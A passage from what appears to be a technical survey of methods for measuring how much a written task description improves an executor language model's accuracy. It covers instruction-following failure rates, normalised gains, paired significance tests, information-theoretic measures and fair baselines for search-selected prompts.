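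GPT-2 received vectors that were close to the words of an instruction about two facts but not identical to them, and the small differences encoded the news-sorting task. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 could sort news after reading the instruction itself. To score a description recovered from a learned prompt, an evaluator has to give the executor the recovered words, because a score obtained with the vectors may be unrelated to what the text says.

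### Instructions that go against habit

Recent tests on ordinary text prompts suggest that large models now follow most clear instructions to depart from a familiar task, but small ones often don't. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models the same items with a standard instruction and with a conflicting one. The conflicting instruction was to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite sentiment, or return twice the answer to a maths problem. They marked all responses against the original answers.

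Their main measure is the instruction-following failure rate. With $y$ as the original answer, and $\hat{y}^{s}$ and $\hat{y}^{ns}$ as the model's answers under the standard and conflicting instructions, it is

$$\mathrm{IFFR} = P\big(\hat{y}^{ns} = y \mid \hat{y}^{s} = y\big).$$

The rate measures how often the model gives the same answer when told not to, counting only the items that it gets right with the standard instruction. Items that the model can't solve therefore don't lower the rate. The table gives the average over three wordings, in percent.

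| Qwen3.5 model | Reading comprehension (RACE-M) | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 95.7 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| 2B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4B | 80.7 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 9B | 25.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27B | 4.2 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

On reading comprehension, the 2B model answered 81% of the questions correctly with the standard instruction, and it almost always gave the same answers when told to choose a wrong option. As an executor, it could give a high score to a description that was the opposite of the truth. Some researchers use small models as executors (Zhou and Ou used one with 7 billion parameters), and a wrong-task run is particularly worthwhile for these models.

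The arithmetic column is harder to interpret. The two smallest models solved fewer than 20 of the 180 problems with the standard instruction, so their rates rest on very few items. The measure also counts a failure only when the model gives the original answer. A model that is told to double 12 and writes 17 hasn't followed the instruction, but it isn't counted as failing. Marking the outputs against the doubled answers as well would have caught such errors. The rise from 5.2% to 17.7% between the two largest models doesn't have this problem, and it shows that a bigger executor doesn't always follow instructions better.

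Wording had a large effect on the mid-sized models. For the 9B model on financial news, the average failure rate was 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. If only one wrong-task instruction is used, the same executor could appear to follow instructions or ignore them depending on the wording, so it is better to use several.

Farajidizaji and Raina tested one family of models with its reasoning mode turned off, and reasoning seems to matter. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that ask for things models rarely see in training. One type gives a model ten easy questions and tells it to get exactly five right. On the English questions of this type, Qwen3-235B scored 58.4% in the version that reasons before answering and 21.9% in the version that doesn't. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 93.9%, GPT-4.1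 30.8% and DeepSeek-V3.1 zero. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 32.6% even though it reasons. Habit alone doesn't explain a low score, because the model also has to keep count. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Descriptions that are nearly right

A wrong-task instruction clearly specifies a different task. Descriptions written by a model can also be only slightly wrong, and an executor may then silently correct them. As the executor, InstructGPT treated flawed descriptions very differently across three tasks from Honovich and colleagues.

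| Description | Task | What the executor did | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add 's' to the end of each word." | Plurals | Often gave the correct plural, such as "lives" for "life" | Too high: it includes corrections by the executor |
| "The friend wrote the following output:" | Passive voice | Often put the sentence in the passive | Too high: the text names no task |
| "Reverse the order of the subject and the object in the sentence." | Passive voice | Swapped the two nouns and kept the verb active | Low, although the description is partly right |
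| "Reverse the input." | Antonyms | Spelled the word backwards | Low, although the executor knew many antonyms |

The plural description accounted for 24% of InstructGPT's attempts at that task. Followed literally, it turns "life" into "lifes". If, hypothetically, 25 of 100 test nouns need a different ending, a literal executor would score 75%, while one that corrects the rule could score 100%. An empty-instruction run wouldn't reveal this correction, because a noun alone doesn't suggest plurals. The empty score could be close to zero, and the description would then get credit for nearly all 100 points. The description did identify the task, but the executor supplied the rule for the other 25 nouns.

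In the passive-voice task, the more informative description scored lower because the executor followed it. Given "The authors supported the scientist", the executor produces "The scientist supported the authors", when the right answer is "The scientist was supported by the authors". Execution accuracy therefore ranks the sentence about the friend higher, even though it is the worse description. A run with an empty instruction might have shown whether the executor would have produced passives without being told to.

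For antonyms, the low score fairly reflects the wording, but it is weak evidence about whether the describer recognized the task, because "reverse" can refer to meaning. A high score with a gold description would show that the executor could do the task and that the wording caused the low score.

One possible reason for the difference is that "lifes" looks like a mistake, while a word spelled backwards is a sensible answer to "Reverse the input". Newer models also correct text that looks like a mistake. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed well-known maths problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer applied. In one, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model decided that this meant temporarily infertile and solved the usual Fibonacci puzzle instead. Another problem included a statement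 that it was not a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which a model treated as a typing error.

To separate misreading a changed condition from overriding it, Jang and colleagues had a judge model check whether the early reasoning had taken in the change, and calculated accuracy only over the attempts where it had. On 34 altered competition problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 49.2% by this measure, while the related Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, scored 59.1%. Both figures have margins of about 7 points, so the difference is suggestive at most, but it runs opposite to *Inverse IFEval*, where reasoning helped. This may be because a model can dismiss an odd condition in a famous puzzle as a mistake more easily than it can an order to answer wrongly.

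An executor that passes a wrong-task run may therefore still correct a description that is almost right. Researchers can check this by working out by hand, for a sample of items, what the description would produce if followed literally, and reporting the executor's score separately for the items where that answer is wrong. For "Add 's'", these items are nouns such as "life" and "box", and any correct plurals the executor gives for them come from its own knowledge.

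## Calculating how much the description adds

Suppose an executor answers the same 200 held-out items with four different instructions. It gets 164 right with the description, 132 with a generic instruction, 120 with an empty instruction and 180 with a gold description. (These numbers are invented.) Let $s(d)$ be the share of correct answers with the description and $s(b)$ the share with a baseline. The *raw gain* is

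$$s(d) - s(b).$$

The description scores 82%, a raw gain of 16 points over the generic instruction (66%) and 22 points over the empty instruction (60%).

The gain over the generic instruction is the better main result if the question is how well the description conveys its task, because any request would have added the other 6 points. A paper should also report the gain over the empty instruction, which shows the effect of the whole text.

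A generic instruction can also score lower than an empty one, as it did on CosmosQA in tests by Ajith and colleagues. It is best to choose the main baseline before the runs and, if the other baseline scores higher, to claim only the smaller gain.

### Raw gain and the room for improvement

Raw gain has a ceiling. An executor that already scores 95% with the baseline can gain at most 5 points, however good the description is. One remedy is to divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

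$$\frac{s(d) - s(b)}{1 - s(b)}.$$

In the example, this is 0.16 / 0.34, or 0.47. The formula can be rewritten as

$$1 - \frac{1 - s(d)}{1 - s(b)},$$

which is the proportion by which errors fell. The executor made 68 errors with the generic instruction and 36 with the description, a drop of 47%.

This measure assumes that the executor could reach 100%, but some items may be too hard for it even with a perfect description, and others may have wrong reference answers. Replacing the 1 in the denominator with the gold description's score allows for this:

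$$\frac{s(d) - s(b)}{s(\text{gold}) - s(b)}.$$

The gold description scores 90%, so the result is 0.16 / 0.24, or 0.67. The description provides two thirds of the improvement that a correct, checked description does.

| Measure | Over the generic instruction | Over the empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | 16 points | 22 points |
| Share of possible improvement | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Share with the gold ceiling | 0.67 | 0.73 |

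In a second invented task, the executor scores 20% with the generic instruction and 55% with the description. This description has much lower execution accuracy than the first (55% against 82%), but its raw gain is 35 points, more than twice as large. Its share of possible improvement is 0.35 / 0.80, or 0.44, slightly less than the first description's 0.47. If a gold description reached only 60% on this task, the second description's share with the gold ceiling would be 0.88, well above the first description's 0.67.

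These results are consistent because the measures are different. Raw gain is how many more items the executor gets right. The share of possible improvement is the fraction of errors that went away, and the gold version compares the description with a good one. Readers can calculate any of these if a report gives the scores themselves.

Both shares become unstable when there is little room for improvement. If the executor gets 196 of 200 items right with the baseline and 198 with the description, the share of possible improvement is 0.50. One more wrong answer with the description would halve it to 0.25. In the first example, one answer changes the share by only about 0.015.

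The ceiling in the gold version is also an estimate and can be too low. In Honovich and colleagues' benchmark, some unchecked human descriptions scored higher than the gold ones. A description that outscores the gold one gets a share above 1, which is odd but can still be interpreted. If the gold description scores below the baseline, however, the sign flips. With a baseline of 66%, a gold score of 64% and a description at 70%, the formula gives −2 even though the description scored highest. In that case, it is better to report only the raw gain and find out why the gold description scored so low. Taking the highest score among several gold descriptions makes this less likely, but some of that score will be luck, as with any instruction picked as the best of many.

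Negative shares are hard to compare across baselines, even though the maximum is always 1. A description that lowers the score by 16 points has a share of −0.47 if the baseline is 66% and −1.6 if it is 90%. The lowest possible share is −0.25 for a baseline of 20% and −9 for a baseline of 90%. A loss is easier to understand in raw points, or as the share of the baseline's correct answers that were lost when the description was added.

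### Testing the gain item by item

A gain of 16 points on 200 items could be partly due to chance. Since the executor answered the same items both times, the right test compares its two answers to each item. Suppose the invented results break down as follows:

| | Right with the description | Wrong with the description |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the generic instruction | 120 | 12 |
| Wrong with the generic instruction | 44 | 24 |

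The description gained 44 items and lost 12. McNemar's test uses only these 56 items, because the other 144 had the same result both times. If the description made no difference, gains and losses would be equally likely. With $g$ items gained and $l$ lost, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(g - l)^2}{g + l} = \frac{(44 - 12)^2}{44 + 12} \approx 18.3.$$

The statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time, and 18.3 only about twice in 100,000 tries. The 12 lost items are worth reading, since a feature they share may point to a mistake in the description.

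The two totals aren't enough for this test. Suppose there were only 50 items, and the executor got 33 right with the generic instruction and 41 with the description, the same percentages as before. If the description gained 8 items and lost none, the statistic is 8.0. If it gained 17 and lost 9, the statistic is 2.5, which is well within the range of chance.

When few items change, an exact calculation called the sign test is safer than the formula. With 11 items gained and 3 lost, the formula gives a statistic of 4.6, which is above 3.84, the usual 5% significance threshold. But if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 5.7% of the time, so the result is just short of significant under the exact test.

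A test shows whether there is a gain but not how large it might be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating a standard error from the item-level differences when comparing models or prompts. Let $\delta_n$ be the score on item $n$ with the description minus the score with the baseline, and $\bar\delta$ the average difference. Then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(\delta_n - \bar\delta\big)^2}.$$

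In the 200-item example, each $\delta_n$ is 1, 0 or −1, and the standard error is 3.6 points. The 95% confidence interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 9 to 23 points. Treating the two runs as if they used different items would give a standard error of 4.3 points and an interval of about 7.5 to 24.5. Pairing adds more precision when the items that are hard in one run also tend to be hard in the other.

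The share of possible improvement, 0.47, is also uncertain. A standard approximation for the ratio of two paired error rates gives an interval of 0.29 to 0.61. Because the interval is so wide, the 0.44 on the second task is not evidence that the second description did worse.

### Repeating the runs

The executor's own randomness also affects the result, because it may answer the same item correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Miller separates this from the luck of which items are in the test. If each item has an underlying probability $p_n$ of a correct answer, $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of a single answer to it, and the executor answers each of the $N$ items $K$ times, the variance of the average score is

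$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right).$$

Repeating the run shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, where the items' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, sampling two answers per item cuts the total variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. Repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires more items.

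Repeats are more useful in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using an example in which a typical model scores 50%. Without pairing or repeats, two models would have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeats reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that the randomness of the answers usually added more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of items did.

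Those figures compare different models. Item difficulty may be even more similar across two runs of the same executor, and pairing would then help more. But if the executor does one task without the description and a different task with it, the items that are hard in one run may be easy in the other.

The $K$ answers to each item should be averaged first, and the standard error calculated from those averages. Treating 200 items with five answers each as 1,000 independent results would make the gain look far more certain than it is. Treating related items, such as several questions about one passage, as independent has the same effect. On the reading benchmark DROP, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for such groups, compared with 0.44 without.

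Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Its method resamples whole questions, because different wordings of one question aren't independent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, works from a table of items instead of two totals, which makes the paired calculation natural.

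Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the randomness with fewer runs. Suppose the answers are true or false and the probabilities of a correct answer are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and the rest become 0. The variance between items then triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats can't reduce it. This is the same total variance as one random answer per item gives at the normal temperature. It is better to use the temperature at which people will actually run the executor, and to repeat the runs.

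### Averaging over tasks

Averaging shares over tasks causes problems that averaging raw gains does not. Suppose a third invented task joins the two above, and on it the baseline scores 98% and the description 96%.

| Task | Baseline | Description | Raw gain | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 66% | 82% | 16 | 0.47 |
| Second | 20% | 55% | 35 | 0.44 |
| Third | 98% | 96% | −2 | −1.00 |
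| Average of the column | 61.3% | 77.7% | 16.3 | −0.03 |

The average share is slightly negative, although the descriptions raised accuracy by 16 points on average. A 2-point loss on the third task cancelled out large gains on the other two, only because the third task had so little room for improvement. Calculating the share from the average scores gives 16.3 / 38.7, or 0.42, which is a much fairer summary.

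This second method is a weighted average of the shares, in which each task counts in proportion to its room for improvement:

$$\frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(d) - s_t(b)\big)}{\sum_t \big(1 - s_t(b)\big)} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, G_t}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = 1 - s_t(b),$$

where $G_t$ is the share on task $t$. Easy tasks therefore have almost no influence on the result. That is usually desirable, but it hides any harm the descriptions do to tasks the executor could already perform, so the table of individual tasks should be published as well. (Ajith and colleagues' relative gain is another way of putting tasks on a common scale.)

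For a claim about a describer in general, the sample size is the number of tasks. A study with 24 tasks has only 24 observations of how good the describer is, even if it marked 10,000 answers for each task. The sign test works here too. If the gain is positive on 18 of the 24 tasks, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

### Measuring the gain in bits

Accuracy can miss a real effect. A description may make the right answer more likely without making it the executor's first choice, and the score then stays the same. If the executor's software reports the probabilities of possible answers, the gain can be measured as the average rise in the log-probability of the correct one:

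$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[ \log_2 p_E(y_n \mid d, x_n) - \log_2 p_E(y_n \mid b, x_n) \Big].$$

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and the description adds one bit for an item for each doubling of the probability of the right answer. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 therefore counts as much as a rise from 0.25 to 0.5, even though the executor will still almost always be wrong at 0.02. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) uses the same ratio to define what a prompt contributes to a particular output when the model answers without reasoning first. A prompt that contributes $b$ bits makes that output $2^b$ times as likely.

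Using probabilities also removes the randomness of sampled answers, which is why Miller recommends it for models that answer directly. But the average is very sensitive to confident mistakes. Suppose a description doubles the probability of the right answer on nine items out of ten, and lowers it from one half to one in a million on the tenth. The first nine items gain 1 bit each and the last loses about 19, so the average is about −1 bit. The median, or the share of items that improved, is therefore worth reporting along with the average.

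The measure also rewards a description for predicting the exact wording of an answer. Pass gives the extreme case of a proof with a random string attached. A prompt that contains the string makes the combined text vastly more likely, so it gets credit for almost all of the string's information without helping with the proof. Similarly, a description can reveal to an executor whether the reference answer is written "Positive" or "positive". Adding up the probabilities of all acceptable forms of the answer before taking the logarithm solves this.

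Executors that reason before answering need a different calculation, because the probability of an answer depends on reasoning that varies from run to run. A few unusually lucky runs can dominate an average, so Pass takes the median over runs and adds a penalty for the length of the reasoning. If a prompt is worth $b$ bits, producing the same output without it typically takes $2^b$ times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Unlike accuracy, this measure counts the work a description saves even if the executor would have reached the right answer without it.

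### Usable information

The measure in bits is closely related to the theory of *usable information*, or V-information. In classical information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about its subject as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decode it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, asked how much information a limited set of models $\mathcal{V}$ can actually use. They defined the uncertainty about $Y$ given $X$ by the predictions of the best model in the set:

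$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathrm{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big].$$

The usable information in $X$ about $Y$ is the amount by which $X$ reduces this uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The set must also include models that ignore $X$. An unhelpful input then can't make the best available predictions worse, so usable information is never negative.

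Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended the measure to single items. They fine-tuned a model twice on the same labels, once with the inputs and once with an empty string in place of each input. An item's score is the log-probability the first model gives its correct label minus the log-probability the second model gives it. An item can have a negative score, even though the information in the whole dataset can't be negative. The lowest-scoring items in one grammar dataset included some with wrong labels. The measure is always in bits, so it can also compare datasets with different numbers of labels. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) adopts it for this common scale.

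For descriptions, the most relevant version is the conditional one, from Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*. It measures how much an addition $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$ for models that already have a baseline $C$:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C, A).$$

Hewitt and colleagues studied how much a language model's internal states reveal about grammar. The usual method scored the internal state and a simple baseline separately, then subtracted the baseline's score. They objected that an internal state could hold only the exceptions that the baseline misses. Such a state would score lower than the baseline, and the subtraction would suggest that it held nothing new. They instead compared the baseline alone with the baseline and the internal state together.

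The same mistake is possible with descriptions. Suppose the demonstrations make it clear that the task is to classify reviews, and the description reads only "If the review mentions the price, answer 'mixed'". Alone, this description would score far below the demonstrations and might seem useless, but adding it to them could fix every error they leave. Comparing against the empty-instruction baseline avoids this mistake as long as the rest of the prompt stays the same.

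In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) applied the conditional measure to written explanations of answers. Their baseline is a sentence that only combines the question and the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They trained one model to predict the answer from this sentence and another to predict it from the sentence and the explanation together. When these baseline sentences were themselves scored as explanations, two older accuracy-based measures gave them high scores because they contain the answer, while REV gave them low scores. A high REV score doesn't mean that an answer is correct, since an explanation can provide new support for a wrong answer.

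### How a fixed executor differs

The formula for an executor's gain in bits looks like conditional usable information, with the rest of the prompt as $C$ and the description as $A$. But its definition uses the best model in a set, which researchers find by training, while an execution score uses a single model without retraining.

A description is the same for every item of a task, so a model trained on that task would learn the rule from the training items, and the description would add nothing, however good it was. The gain exists only because the executor hasn't had this training. It measures how much the description adds for one particular executor, and could be different for another.

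The baseline also differs between a fine-tuned model and an executor. A model fine-tuned on empty inputs learns how common each label is. On a task with two equally common labels, it gives each a probability of one half, so no input can add more than one bit. An executor with no instruction may instead predict that a film review will continue, and give the correct label a probability of only 0.01. If the description raises this to 0.9, the gain is about 6.5 bits, most of which comes from the executor switching from continuing the review to answering with a label. Rescaling the permitted labels' probabilities to add up to 1, both with and without the description, removes this part of the gain.

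A fixed executor can't ignore a misleading description, so its average gain can be negative. Results in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) show how this happens. The paper replaces the two fine-tuned models with one unchanged model and two prompts, one with solved examples and one with the same labels but no inputs. Its method therefore measures the value of the inputs rather than of a description, but the calculation is otherwise the same.

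In a test where the largest GPT-3 model judged whether sentences were grammatical, the inputs added an average of 1.2 bits when the model's answer was right and −7.7 bits when it was wrong. The model was right 72% of the time, so the average over all sentences was about −1.3 bits. This average is negative because the model was too confident in its wrong answers. Under the original definition, the information in the inputs cannot be negative.

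Lu and colleagues also checked whether the scores depended on the choice of examples. The median correlation between item scores from different sets of examples was 0.71, but in 23% of cases the correlation was below 0.3. The average score didn't differ significantly between sets in their reported results for one of the larger datasets. An average gain in bits may therefore be fairly stable even when the values for individual items are not.

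### Normalised simulatability gain

The share of possible improvement also appears in research on whether models explain their own behaviour accurately. *Simulatability* is how well a person or model can predict another model's outputs with the help of an explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, introduced *normalised simulatability gain*, or NSG:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with explanation}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without explanation}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without explanation}}}.$$

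In Mayne and colleagues' tests, a model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer and predicts what the first model will say about a slightly different patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they misled the predictor. Mayne and colleagues warn that NSG varies more when the denominator is small.

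Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, an NSG of 11% to 36.5%. Averages can hide failures here as well, since Gemma 3 12B had an overall NSG of 33.7% but scored −30.4% on a set of moral dilemmas. To combine results, they averaged the accuracies before calculating NSG, which avoids the problem with averaging shares.

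Dividing the raw gain by the room for improvement can change a ranking. Qwen 3 4B's explanations had a slightly larger raw gain than Claude Opus 4.5's (7.44 points against 7.38). But predictors were already better at predicting Claude without explanations, which left less room for improvement, so Claude's NSG was higher (28.4% against 24.2%).

NSG reduces the relative difference between weak and strong predictors but doesn't remove it. Three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12 points from explanations, while two stronger ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained only about 5. Calculating NSG from the published accuracies gives 33% to 36% for the weaker group and about 23% for the stronger one. The comparison is rough because the stronger predictors made far fewer predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the raw gain and also notes that it can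 be close to zero when accuracy without the explanation is already high.

NSG also has a version of the gold ceiling. Some models answer the same question differently from run to run, so even a perfect predictor would make mistakes. Mayne and colleagues used repeated answers to estimate the highest possible NSG, which was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The two models have nearly the same NSG (35.6% and 34.9%), but Qwen's explanations reach 46% of its estimated maximum and Gemma's reach 38%.

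The choice of baseline can reverse a trend. In the main tests, the smallest Qwen 3 model had the lowest NSG in its family. When the researchers changed the baseline so that the predictor no longer saw the model's original answer, the same model had the highest. It gave almost the same answer to every question, so seeing one answer was enough to predict most of the others. With the new baseline, the benefit of seeing that answer was counted as part of the explanation's effect. In the same way, a baseline without the demonstrations would count their effect as part of the description's.

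### When the baseline moves

A gain can also fall because the baseline rises. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make its stated rules match its behaviour. The model wrote rules for handling sensitive requests, such as those involving private information. One version of the training changed the rules to fit the model's responses, and another did the reverse.

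The result was tested by having Gemini 2.5 Flash predict, with and without the relevant rule, whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Accuracy without the rule | NSG | Accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.0% | −0.09 | 70.6% |
| After training the rules | 73.2% | 0.81 | 94.9% |
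| After training the responses | 78.5% | −0.29 | 72.3% |

Training the rules worked very well by this measure. Training the responses lowered NSG from −0.09 to −0.29 because Gemini became much better at predicting the model's behaviour without the rule. The fall doesn't necessarily mean the explanations got worse, since predictions made with the rule were no less accurate and may have improved slightly (the difference of 1.7 points is only about seven requests).

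This affected both parts of the formula. The raw gain fell from −2.4 to −6.2 points, mostly because the baseline rose. The higher baseline also left less room for improvement, so the same loss gave a more negative result. Dividing the 6.2-point loss by the original room of 27 points would have given −0.23 instead of −0.29.

Pres and colleagues think the original rules were too vague to produce distinctive behaviour. Training the model to follow them made it respond in a generally cautious way, which Gemini predicted anyway. They note that NSG was designed to compare explanations of fixed behaviour, and here the behaviour changed. They also say part of the drop may be real, because the model may not have followed its rules on new requests. The training did make the model safer, reducing the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 15% to 0.5%.

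The same thing can happen to a description when someone replaces the executor. Suppose a new executor also scores 82% with the description from the first example, but 76% instead of 66% with the generic instruction. The raw gain falls from 16 points to 6 and the share of possible improvement from 0.47 to 0.25, even though the description is the same. Anyone who reports a change in the gain over time should therefore give both scores, so that readers can see which one changed.

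## Judging the gain from an instruction chosen by search

The calculations so far assume someone chose the description before scoring it. Often, though, a program such as APE tries dozens or hundreds of candidates and keeps the one that scores highest on some labelled items. Most newer programs of this kind, called prompt optimizers, also rewrite their best candidates and test them again.

Comparing an instruction chosen by search with a single run on an empty instruction is unfair for two reasons. The chosen instruction may have scored well by chance on the items used to select it, and scoring it on new items removes that advantage. It may also suit the executor for reasons unrelated to the task, because any large collection of texts, even meaningless ones, contains some that work better than others. Comparing it with the best of an equal number of contentless texts removes this second advantage.

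### Luck on a small validation set

Suppose a search tests 100 equally good instructions, each giving the executor a 50% chance of getting each item right. On 20 validation items, a typical instruction scores 10, but the highest-scoring of the 100 averages 15.5, or 77%. The table shows the expected top score for other sizes of search.

| Validation items | 1 candidate | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
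|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50.0% | 67.0% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 62.5% |
| 500 | 50.0% | 53.4% | 55.6% |

Each of these winners would average 50% on fresh items. More validation items reduce the inflation, but slowly. With 100 candidates and 500 items, it is still more than 5 points.

The table assumes that the candidates make independent errors. In practice they tend to fail on the same hard items, so their scores move together and one is less likely to stand out by luck. The real inflation is therefore usually smaller than the table shows, but its size is hard to know in advance, so it is safer to hold out a set of items from the search. If a researcher runs several optimizers and reports only the one with the highest test score, the test set has become part of the search.

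### Giving contentless text the same number of tries

Candidates usually differ in quality as well as luck. Let $t$ be the standard deviation of their true accuracies, $s$ the standard error of each validation score, and $z_k$ the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100). If both kinds of variation are roughly normal, the winner's validation score exceeds the average candidate's accuracy by about

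$$z_k\sqrt{t^2+s^2},$$

and its accuracy on fresh items exceeds that average by about

$$z_k\,\frac{t^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}.$$

As an invented example, suppose a search tests 100 meaningless strings on 64 validation items, and the strings' true accuracies average 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of each measured accuracy is then about 6 points. The winning string would score about 80% on the validation items and 68% on fresh ones. About 12 points of its 20-point lead over the average would therefore be due to chance, but the other 8 would be a real gain, even though the string doesn't describe the task.

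If a search over descriptions finds one that scores 70% on fresh items, it beats a typical meaningless string by 10 points but the best of 100 by only 2. The second comparison is the fair one, and it takes five steps:

1. Before the search, set aside test items that neither search will use.
2. Write as many contentless texts as the search has candidates. They can be random words, unrelated sentences or generic instructions.
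3. Score them on the same validation items as the descriptions, with the same template, and keep the best.
4. Mark both winners on the test items and compare them item by item, as with any other baseline.
5. Repeat both searches several times with different random seeds, because a single search may be lucky or unlucky.

Some optimizers score every candidate on all the validation items, while others drop weak candidates early. For these optimizers, matching the number of executor calls is fairer than matching the number of candidates.

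A full second search can take many calls (10,240 for 160 texts on 64 items). An alternative that takes fewer is to score about 20 contentless texts and subtract $s^2$ from the variance of their scores to estimate $t^2$. The second formula then predicts how well the best of a larger number would do.

### Random strings as competitors

In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of comparison on separators, the short texts between an input and its answer, such as "Answer:". For each of nine classification datasets, they drew 160 strings of random tokens from the model's vocabulary, scored each on 64 labelled examples, and tested the best on separate items. Every prompt contained one demonstration. The baseline, "Answer:", is a contentless cue because it doesn't describe a task.

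The main competing method was OPRO, an optimizer that prompts a language model with earlier texts and their scores to write a better one. It also had 160 tries. The table gives average accuracy over the nine datasets for seven of the study's eight models.

| Model | "Answer:" | One random string | Best of 160 random strings | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.5 | 46.9 | 62.3 | 62.0 |
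| GPT-2 XL | 50.3 | 45.1 | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.4 | 60.8 | 75.5 | 76.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 74.0 | 73.3 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.8 | 60.7 | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 65.0 | 61.0 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.2 | 76.3 | 81.9 | 80.3 |
| Average | 65.3 | 60.6 | 71.2 | 71.4 |

An unselected random string did worse than "Answer:" on all seven models, so random text isn't good in itself. The selected strings came within 1% of OPRO. OPRO's texts gained 10.8 points on average over one random string, but only 0.2 over the best of 160.

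On a news-sorting task with Llama 2 7B, OPRO selected "The new text is the following:" and a variant of OPRO selected "00:57". Both scored 92.2% on the selection examples, as did the best random string, though none of the three describes sorting news.

The comparison on the eighth model, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, included stronger methods. Over seven datasets, random strings averaged 73.7 and APE 73.8, but the better version of EvoPrompt, which makes new prompts from old ones, averaged 77.1. Search by a language model can therefore beat random search, here by 3.4 points. Two sets of prompts written by people averaged 71.1 and 68.2.

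Lu and colleagues also tried random strings on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Mistral 7B and five demonstrations. The average string scored 37.8%, "Let's think step by step" scored 38.3%, and the best of up to 160 strings scored 47.3%. This result is less secure than the others. The individual scores for the phrase and the best strings are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 test problems, and the paper doesn't make clear whether these were also used to select the best strings. If they were, luck could account for the whole increase.

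The study also tested separators rather than descriptions, and its models date from 2023 or earlier. Random strings might be less competitive when the executor is a current model, and the instruction-trained models in the table varied less than most of the others.

### Gains over a prompt that describes the task

Many recent studies start from a prompt that already states the task, so a gain of zero means only that the search did not improve on that prompt.

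*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez et al., 2026) tested six optimizers on eight models, using 559 chess puzzles for the search and another 559 for the test. The starting prompt, "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move," already stated the task. The executor also received the position, the legal moves and, in most cases, rules for the answer format.

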